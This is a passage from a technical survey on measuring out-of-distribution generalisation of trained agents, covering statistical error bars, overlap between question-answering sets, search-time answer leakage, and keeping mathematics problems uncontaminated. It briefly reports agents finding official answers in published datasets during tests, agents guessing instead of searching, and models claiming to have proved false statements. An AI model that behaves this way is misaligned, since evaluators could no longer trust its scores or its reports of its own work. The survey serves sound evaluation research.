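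The raw averages are also misleading because each agent's average leaves out a different environment. The BabyAI agent's average omits BabyAI, where the untrained model scored 67.0, far above its score in any other environment. The untrained model averages 30.0 in the remaining four, so most of the gap between the BabyAI agent's 26.8 and the other agents' averages comes from this omission rather than from training. Of these measures, the held-out gain in each environment, shown next to the starting score, is the hardest to misread.

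### Noise from tasks and noise from attempts

Some of these differences may be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If an agent answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 50% on 30 problems, the number in a year's AIME, has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 32% to 68%.

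This noise has two parts. A different set of problems might have been easier or harder, and the same model might have answered the same problems differently on another attempt. Running the model K times on every problem and averaging reduces only the second part:

variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance between attempts / K) / n

Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. The variance between problems is 1/12, and the average variance between runs on the same problem is 1/6. For 30 problems, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one run to 6.5 with four, but more runs cannot bring it below 5.3. Reducing it to 2 points would take more than 200 problems.

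Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, does not solve this. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, the model now always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 30 problems, the standard error is again 9.1 points.

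The noise that a standard error should include depends on the claim. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) points out that the variance between attempts is enough if only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. For a claim about competition mathematics in general, the standard error must also include the variance between questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on new mathematics competitions, with four attempts per problem, and compute their intervals as if every answer were independent. For 30 problems at 50%, that gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Under Miller's assumptions, this is too large for a claim about those 30 problems (3.7 points) and too small for one about similar problems (6.5).

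Training also adds noise, because a second run with a different random seed produces a somewhat different agent. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment three times for this reason. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts per task but reported no error bars. Their TextCraft test has 100 tasks, so a score of 34% has a standard error of up to 4.7 points. The average gain from training on TextCraft was 0.74 points higher than from training on SearchQA, a difference too small to show which is better. The BabyAI agent's 18-point drop on WebShop's 200 test tasks is much too large to result from the choice of tasks.

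### Average success and success at least once

The measure Xi and colleagues use, avg@8, is the average score over eight attempts at each task. With more attempts it estimates the same quantity more precisely. Pass@k is a different quantity, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

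where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in eight attempts, the average is 25%, but pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have an expected avg@8 of 50%, but pass@8 is 50% for the first and over 99% for the second. If training made the second agent always succeed, its avg@8 would double and its pass@8 would barely change. A rise in avg@k on held-out tasks can therefore mean that the agent has become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

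### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A before-and-after comparison uses the same tasks twice, and both versions of the agent tend to find the same ones hard. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the variance between attempts was typically larger than the variance between questions once results were paired. Repeated attempts therefore help more with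 measuring gains than with measuring a single score.

When two agents each have one success or failure per task, researchers can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each should succeed on about half of those tasks. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* applies the test to a fine-tuned Ministral model on 64 held-out tasks in ScienceWorld. Giving the agent records of similar past episodes raised its successes from 10 tasks (15.6%) to 18 (28.1%). The improvement is large, but the test reached only p < 0.1.

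The p-value depends on how many tasks the agent gained and lost to produce the net difference of eight. If it had solved eight tasks that it used to fail and still solved all the others it used to solve, p would be about 0.008. If it had gained twelve tasks and lost four, p would be about 0.08.

A paired bootstrap also works with partial credit or several attempts per task. It draws tasks at random, with replacement, to form a sample the same size as the test set, and keeps both agents' results for each task together. It then computes the difference between the agents' scores on that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

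Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the bootstrap and the standard-error formula both gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The untrained Ministral model solved none of the 61 held-out ALFWorld tasks, which gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to fail every such task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The Wilson interval for zero out of 61 runs up to about 6%, and for a perfect score on 30 AIME problems it runs down to about 89%.

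### Tasks that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but many tests draw groups of tasks from one source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions each of ten templates, still 100 problems, it was 9.2. The textbook factor by which such grouping increases the standard deviation is

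√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. Here ρ was about 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was about 3.5, because the 100 templates made up much of the available pool and so varied less from draw to draw than the formula assumes.

In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, results within a repository were much less alike, with ρ around 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

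Analysts can resample whole sources instead of single tasks, but this fails when there are few sources. With two repositories, Qiu's resampled 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Out-of-distribution tests of agents often have this problem, because a study may hold out only two or three task types or a handful of environments. In Xi and colleagues' results, the SearchQA agent's scores in the other four environments changed by +18.48, +1.62, −9.81 and +13.33. If those environments were a random sample of possible ones, the average gain of 5.91 would have a standard error of 6.3. The researchers chose them deliberately, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that results from four environments establish little about another.

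### Effective robustness

Models that do well in distribution often do well out of distribution too, simply because they are better models. Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing a model's out-of-distribution score with the score expected from its in-distribution score:

effective robustness = O − β(I)

The function β is a trend fitted to the scores of a set of ordinary models. If models that score 80% in distribution usually score 60% on the shifted test, one of them that scores 65% there has an effective robustness of 5 points.

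The idea comes from image classification. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran many existing classifiers on them. Nearly all did worse than on the old images, but their ranking hardly changed, and the classifiers lay close to a line when new accuracy was plotted against old. Most training improvements moved a classifier along such lines. CLIP was well above the lines on several shifted tests, though the sketches and paintings in its training data, described earlier, account for part of that advantage.

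For language models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect and mixed. Balunovic and colleagues plot models' scores on AIME 2024 against their scores on AIME 2025, but they base the expected line on human contestants, on the expectation that a model that matches the top tenth of people one year should do about the same the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this line predicts, which the researchers attribute to contamination. They also found rank correlations above 0.8 between three 2025 competitions, so models keep roughly the same order across them. However, a rank correlation does not show that the relationship is linear, and the competitions are similar.

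Results for agents fit the pattern less well. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of a training run in Sokoban, success there rose from about 50% to 82%, but the average in the three other environments fell from 22.3% to 21.4%. That average would have risen too if the results followed a rising line. This result follows one model through training, whereas the image-classification trends compare separately built models, so it does not rule out a trend across agents.

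The longer run also allowed a matched comparison. Like effective robustness, this accounts for in-distribution performance, but it does not need a fitted line. The Sokoban agent now had a larger in-distribution gain than the agents trained in ALFWorld and WebShop, and it still ranked ahead of both on held-out environments. Matching is harder for agents from different companies, because it requires a test that is in-distribution for all of them, and their training data are rarely public.

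## How new are held-out question-answering sets?

Several research groups have trained search agents on some question sets and tested them on others, which researchers often call out-of-distribution. These agents answer a question by querying a search engine, usually over a copy of Wikipedia, and reading the results. How much is new in the held-out sets depends on where the questions came from, what text the agent searches and how the scorer checks answers.

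### How multi-hop questions are built

A multi-hop question requires several facts, each of which helps to find the next. An example from the MuSiQue dataset is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" An agent can find that Giles died in Belfast, then that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and finally that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's two-hop questions. According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), 80% are bridge questions, which often require finding a person or thing in one passage that leads to the next, and 20% ask for a comparison. 2WikiMultiHopQA's creators composed questions with hand-written rules, and *ConRAG* (2026) reports a total of 192,606. One rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", so the question doesn't state that the agent must find the father first. Bamboogle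 has only 125 questions, which Press and colleagues wrote by hand in 2022.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other, then paid people to phrase each chain as one question. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

Their main concern was that models skip hops. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k hops with probability p^k. At p = 0.8, that is 51% for three hops. If the model can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r, a good test needs

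r < p^k

A model may be able to answer a multi-step question without completing every step. To answer one HotpotQA question, a model should first identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, then find his best-known satirical novel. It can skip the first step because the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel. To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues removed the earlier answer from each later question and discarded question pairs that trained models could still solve. A model that read only one paragraph then reached an F1 of 32.0 on MuSiQue, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These models chose among only 10 or 20 supplied paragraphs, so the shortcut would be harder to use for an agent searching all of Wikipedia.

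How questions are divided into training and test sets matters even more. Two multi-hop questions can look different but share a hop, so Trivedi and colleagues made sure that no single-hop question, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph appeared in both sets. When they divided the questions at random instead, a standard model's F1 rose from 42.3 to 87.3. The F1 of a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question rose from 3.4 to 69.5, so it must have been exploiting answers and paragraphs repeated from the training set.

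### Search-R1 and its seven test sets

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models to search. When the model writes a query between two markers, the harness returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continues until it answers or runs out of turns. The reward is 1 for an answer that exactly matches a reference and 0 for any other answer. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and from HotpotQA. The researchers called five other test sets out-of-domain.

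Two simpler systems were compared with the agent. One was the same model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, but without a search engine. The other was a retrieval baseline that had no training on these questions. It used the question itself as its only search query and passed the results to an instruction-tuned version of the model. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter models.

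| Test set | Hops | Label | Trained, no search | Retrieval baseline | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One | In | 29.7 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA | Several | In | 24.2 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| TriviaQA | One | Out | 53.9 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | One | Out | 20.2 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several | Out | 27.3 | 23.5 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | Several | Out | 8.3 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
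| Bamboogle | Several | Out | 29.6 | 20.8 | 43.2 |

Search-R1 beat the model trained without search by an average of 18.7 points on the two in-distribution sets and 14.2 points on the other five. The two models differ in their access to Wikipedia as well as in what they learned, so these averages don't show that about three quarters of the benefit of training transferred. On PopQA, Search-R1 beat the model trained without search by 25.5 points, but the retrieval baseline, which had no training on such questions, beat it by 19.0 points.

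Search-R1's average advantage over the retrieval baseline is 13.3 points in distribution and 12.5 out of distribution. This comparison is also mixed, because the baseline searches only once, so transfer may be less complete than those figures suggest. The score of Search-o1, an untrained agent that can search repeatedly, is closer to a "before" score. Search-R1 beats it by 28.8 points in distribution and 20.0 out of distribution. The share of the advantage retained out of distribution is therefore 76%, 95% or 70%, depending on the baseline. None of the three gives a true "before" score, partly because Jin and colleagues had to use instruction-tuned models for the untrained baselines, since the base models could not follow the instructions.

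The averages also don't show how results differed between single-hop and multi-hop sets. The 3-billion-parameter base model, trained in the same way, beat its counterpart without search by 13.2 points on TriviaQA and 26.2 on PopQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue the two were within a point of each other, and on Bamboogle the model with search answered 11 questions correctly, while its counterpart answered 28. All its scores on the held-out multi-hop sets were within five points of the retrieval baseline's. This may be because it had learned to look up one fact and little more. The instruction-tuned version did better on the three multi-hop sets, gaining 4 to 7 points.

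### The same sets under different labels

Other groups use many of the same sets but label them differently. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which made 2WikiMultiHopQA in-domain. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused part of that training data and added 8,000 questions from MuSiQue. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) labels all seven Wikipedia sets in-domain and reserves "out-of-domain" for tests that use an online search service.

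| Test set | Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Song and colleagues, 2025 | Hao and colleagues, April 2026 | Shen and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | In | In | In | In |
| Natural Questions | In | – | – | In |
| TriviaQA, PopQA | Out | – | – | In |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Out | In | In | In |
| MuSiQue | Out | Out | In | In |
| Bamboogle | Out | Out | Out | In |
| MoreHopQA | – | – | Out | – |
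| FRAMES | – | – | Out | Out |
| GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch | – | – | – | Out |

Some of these differences follow from the training data, but Shen and colleagues also use a different rule. The first three groups separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests by whether the agent trained on questions from the same dataset, whereas Shen and colleagues separate them by whether the agent uses a local Wikipedia server or the live web.

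The choice of labels changes which gains count as "out-of-domain", so these gains do not measure the same thing across these papers. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to watch a search agent and intervene when it strays from its goal. This raised the agent's average F1 on the seven Wikipedia sets by 6.66 points, which they report as an in-domain gain. With Search-R1's labels, the same scores would be reported as gains of 6.0 points in distribution and 6.9 points out of distribution.

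### How separate are the Wikipedia sets?

Search-R1's five held-out sets have much in common with its training sets. In both, the agent searches the same 2018 Wikipedia with the same retriever, reads three passages at a time and gives a short answer that must match a reference. The mix of questions changes, so this is mainly covariate shift. An agent that has learned which queries work with this retriever can use that knowledge on the held-out sets too.

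MuSiQue may also share questions with the training data. Trivedi and colleagues built its questions from single-hop questions in five datasets: SQuAD, MLQA, T-REx, Zero Shot RE and Natural Questions, which is one of Search-R1's two training sources. Their careful split separates MuSiQue's own training and test questions but not MuSiQue from Natural Questions, so a test question could contain a single-hop question that Search-R1 was trained on word for word. They do not report how many single-hop questions came from each dataset, so the size of the overlap is unknown, but it would be easy to measure because MuSiQue includes the single-hop questions behind each item.

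Checking for overlap between training and evaluation questions can turn up a few matches even within a well-made dataset. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excluded 22 of MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions because they matched a question or sub-question in the development set.

The sets also share an answer format. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *SimpleWikiSearch*, scored the same answers by F1 and by asking a language model whether they were factually correct. On 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 67.9 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had 82.3, but the language model judged 90.3% and 89.7% of their answers correct, respectively. GPT-5.4's F1 was probably lower because its answers were longer or worded differently. Exact match is stricter than F1, so an agent trained with it as the reward can improve on every held-out set just by learning to answer briefly. This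 may explain some of Search-R1's advantage over untrained baselines.

The held-out scores are still good evidence that training to search carries over to new questions about Wikipedia, but they are weak evidence about searching anywhere else. On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored more than twice as high as the model without search, and shared hops are unlikely to explain its similar gains on Bamboogle and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

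### Moving to the open web

Tests on the live web change more of the task. The agent encounters forums, company sites and contradictory pages, and a commercial search engine ranks them differently from a local retriever. GAIA combines web search with reasoning, and BrowseComp tests whether agents can find hard-to-find facts. xBench-DeepSearch also requires long searches. Shen and colleagues tested their steering model on three such sets without further training. Average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on FRAMES and from 16.8% to 23.8% on GAIA. On xBench-DeepSearch it stayed at 49.5%, but the share of questions solved at least once in four attempts rose from 65% to 72%.

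Whether FRAMES is an open-web test depends on how the model searches. Shen and colleagues ran it with online search, while Xiong and Zhang ran its 824 questions on an offline copy of Wikipedia, where GPT-5.4 answered 84% of a sample correctly. The questions average 28 words, against 16 for HotpotQA, and a small Qwen model needed about as many turns for them as for MuSiQue. Run offline, FRAMES tests harder questions in a familiar environment, and using live search changes the environment as well.

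### Answers found during the test

The live web also contains copies of the tests, so a search agent can come across the answers during the test even if its model's training data included no test items.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They used a language model to look for shortcuts and errors in 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of multi-step web tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer in the published dataset or a research paper. Some agents also raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the search, and neither behavior would have been visible from the accuracy score alone.

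Eight cases are few, but the rate depends heavily on how widely a test has spread. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose steps they could inspect. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. The agent reached a page with the answer on 24% of questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian entrance exams, compared with 1% to 8% in the other five sets.

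Finding the answer to a question greatly improved accuracy on that question. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time when it reached a page containing the answer and 79% of the time one turn later. The first figure is low partly because turns without an answer counted as wrong. Leaks that revealed only the benchmark's name or the question's context did not consistently help.

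The effect on the whole score was smaller and is harder to establish. Without the questions whose answers leaked, the agent's MedMCQA score would fall from 87.3% to about 85%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. That matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions with no sign of a leak, 20.8%. But the agent found an explicit leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points. The rest must come from something else, such as leaks that the detector missed or easier questions in one group. On MedQA, the same comparison gives a negative inflation, because the agent did better on questions with no sign of a leak.

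A high leak rate can also inflate scores very little. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

### Offline corpora, blocked sites and new questions

A fixed offline corpus gives every agent the same pages and lets evaluators repeat the test exactly. Xiong and Zhang built one from the English Wikipedia of June 2026, with 7.2 million articles and three tools: search, open a page and submit an answer. Copies of test questions are much less likely to appear in this corpus than on the open web. However, Wikipedia is also the environment in which many search agents were trained. Older reference answers may also not match a newer snapshot.

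Even a controlled corpus is free of leaked answers only for some tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no leaked MedQA answers when testing Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But Valyu's leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Blocking known sources of leaks keeps the rest of the web available, but the list of blocked sources is never complete. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports that an improved detector found 11 leaked solutions that its earlier one had missed in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points, so rerunning is fairer than counting every leak as a failure.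 Outsiders can rarely do the same for commercial agents, which often show only a summary and a list of pages visited.

Newly written questions avoid existing copies. If they concern recent facts, the model is also less likely to know the answer already, a problem that offline corpora and blocklists do not address. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the question of whether search agents are searching or just verifying what they know. In Jin and colleagues' tests, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered 41% of TriviaQA questions without any search, and reinforcement learning without search raised this to about 54%. Running each question with search turned off gives a rough measure of how much a test depends on memory.

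New questions are expensive, and small sets give imprecise scores. Search-R1 scored 43.2% on Bamboogle, but with only 125 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 9 points each way. Questions also stop being new once people publish and discuss them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found leaks even for benchmarks released in 2025. They recommend private or access-controlled test sets, which stay new for longer but prevent outsiders from examining the questions.

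Comparing an agent's scores before and after training does not necessarily cancel out the effect of leaked answers. Jin and colleagues' agent searched more as training progressed. On the open web, an agent that searches more may also find more leaked answers, which would inflate the measured transfer. Researchers can check for this by comparing leak rates in the logs from before and after training.

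## How are mathematics problems kept new?

An agent solving competition mathematics usually works without a search engine, so unlike a search agent, it can see published solutions only in its training data. If it has memorised one, it gets the same score as a model that worked the problem out. Evaluators therefore use problems from contests held after a model's release, alter old problems, generate problems with a program, or keep problems secret.

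### When a model can finish the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorised MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models wrote the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, did so for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

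Sometimes even less text was enough. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different question about divisors.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

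| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench problems. Minerva Math dates from 2022, so a test can be public for years without a model learning its wording. A score of zero for recalling that wording doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated, though, because a model may have seen the same problem in other words.

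These results cast doubt on several claims about reinforcement learning. In 2025, research groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics after training with very little real feedback, and in one study even with random or incorrect rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced that result on MATH-500 and found that Llama gained little or nothing from the same training. They considered whether Qwen had memorised the problems, so that training only helped it recall the answers, or was so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped. If the second explanation were right, random rewards should also help on problems Qwen had never seen.

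To check this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are often long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct value is 100 scores about 0.75.

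They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and kept 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

The researchers also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. Their training method, GRPO, limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability, in this case to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random increases and decreases largely cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit doesn't restrict increases. On average, random rewards therefore make the model's most confident choices even more likely. On MATH-500, those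 choices often include a memorised answer.

Qwen's base model had never been trained on the chat format used in the tests, and it scored far lower with that format than without it. Reinforcement learning mostly brought its score back up to what the base model could already achieve on plain text, which explains much of the apparent gain.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised MATH-500, but memorisation may not explain all of the gain from random rewards. Besides being new, the generated problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring only arithmetic and using a different reward. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long decimals. Even so, a higher MATH-500 score after training a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence of new reasoning ability, because training can make memorised answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated problems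 and with several families of models.

### Contests held after a model's release

MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, tests models on new competitions within hours or days after they end. The excess in AIME 2024 scores described earlier was often 10 to 20 points, and it reached about 40 for one model, QwQ-Preview-32B. It was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student competition whose problems are less likely to be in training sets. The completion test also suggests that models had trained on AIME 2024 questions, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish a fifth of them but none from 2025.

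A new contest can still contain old problems. Contest writers draw on shared techniques, and although organisers check for originality, they can't search every past contest and forum. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search for earlier versions and found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and for one HMMT problem. If a model could solve those eight AIME problems only from memory, they would add 27 percentage points to its score. The real effect is probably much smaller, because most of the eight were easy enough for strong models to solve anyway.

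The protection also applies only to models released before the contest. GPT-5 had the highest average in MathArena's 2025 results, 91.3% across four competitions, but OpenAI released it in August, and the competitions were held in the first half of the year. MathArena marks such results. They may still be fair, but the contest date no longer guarantees that. Each contest also has few problems, and standard errors on thirty problems are large, as discussed earlier.

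The contests have also become too easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, reports that models had saturated the original competitions within a year. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and 74% on research-level questions. MathArena now takes many of its questions from research papers published in the previous few months. A language model drafts the questions and checks that earlier work does not already contain the answers, and a team member reviews them. Because the papers are public, the evaluators turn off web search so that models can't look up the answers, but this makes the test less like the way mathematicians use these models.

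### Altered problems

Evaluators can also change the numbers, names or conditions in an old problem so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. GSM-Symbolic (2024) did this with templates for school word problems and found that the models of the time generally lost accuracy when only the numbers changed. Models have since largely mastered school problems, and researchers have moved on to olympiad questions.

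*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which models will still solve a problem after its inputs change. For each olympiad problem, mathematicians write a program that calculates the answer from variable inputs. The paper reports that the resulting variants can systematically mislead models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

One of their templates shows how much a change of numbers can matter. In a triangle ABC, the line that halves the angle at B meets AC at X. A circle passes through A, B and X, and Y is another point on it with CY = CX. The line XY meets BC at E, and the task is to write the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. With s = BC + AB, the steps of the program reduce to

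BE = BC² · (s² − CA²) / (s · (BC · s + CA²))

If BC, CA and AB are 108, 126 and 39, BE is 702/49 and the answer is 751. With these lengths, the circle touches the line BC at B, which allows a shortcut. If the lengths are instead 100, 120 and 40, the circle crosses the line at a second point, the shortcut fails, and the answer is 6,997. A model that solves only the first version may have memorised its answer, or it may have used a valid argument that works only for those numbers.

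Templates can also produce wrong reference answers. This program searches only for fractions with denominators below 1,000. Sides of 101, 127 and 41 satisfy its stated conditions, but the exact value of BE has a denominator of 1,442,294. Unless another check removes such cases, the scorer will mark a correct answer as wrong, and the alteration will appear to have made the model fail.

Altered problems can also be too similar to the originals. Balunovic and colleagues object that they require the same reasoning, so a model that has memorised a method can pass. Qiu's results for GSM-Symbolic showed that variants of one template also provide less evidence than the same number of separate problems.

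Changing a condition in a problem can make its statement false, and a model should then reject it. MathArena tests whether models do so with 87 items based on research papers from February to April 2026. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models often claimed to have proved false statements, even though the strongest models did very well on ordinary proof competitions.

### Generated problems

A program can write as many new problems from scratch as needed and control how they differ from the training problems. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 templates from areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics to test three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory tests use harder versions of the training problems. Compositional tests combine skills that the model practised separately, and transformative tests need a new strategy.

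| Axis | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that use at most n − 1 each of a, b and c |

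In the transformative pair, the training problem can be solved by cases. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, or 130 in total. For the test problem, listing cases becomes unmanageable as n grows. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. Exploratory generalisation improved most, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 at a harder level. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on the two easiest levels of highest-common-factor problems raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

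The model rarely combined skills it had learned separately. Its accuracy on one skill, polygon rotation, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but it improved little or not at all on most tasks that combined skills. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one made those gains much smaller.

Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on some of the easier problems. On matrix-rank problems, training raised accuracy on the familiar ones by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative ones from 70% to 40%.

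These results depend on how well the researchers identified the skills that each problem needs. The polynomials in the compositional example factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that combined only the two trained skills would find the real roots of each polynomial, see that none are shared, and wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To solve the problem, the model needs to factor the polynomials or apply Euclid's algorithm to them, a standard method that it may have seen in pretraining. Failure on this problem is therefore only weak evidence that the model can't combine skills.

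The experiments also used small models that are now old, and they measured only what one short training run added. The individual problems were new, but many were of types that are common in textbooks and so were probably in the pretraining data.

### Unpublished problems

Working mathematicians can supply problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten such research problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss them with AI systems except through services that keep no data. The organisers first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of the ten. They dropped one other candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. They dropped a second at its author's request because a model's search found a paper from which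 the answer quickly followed.

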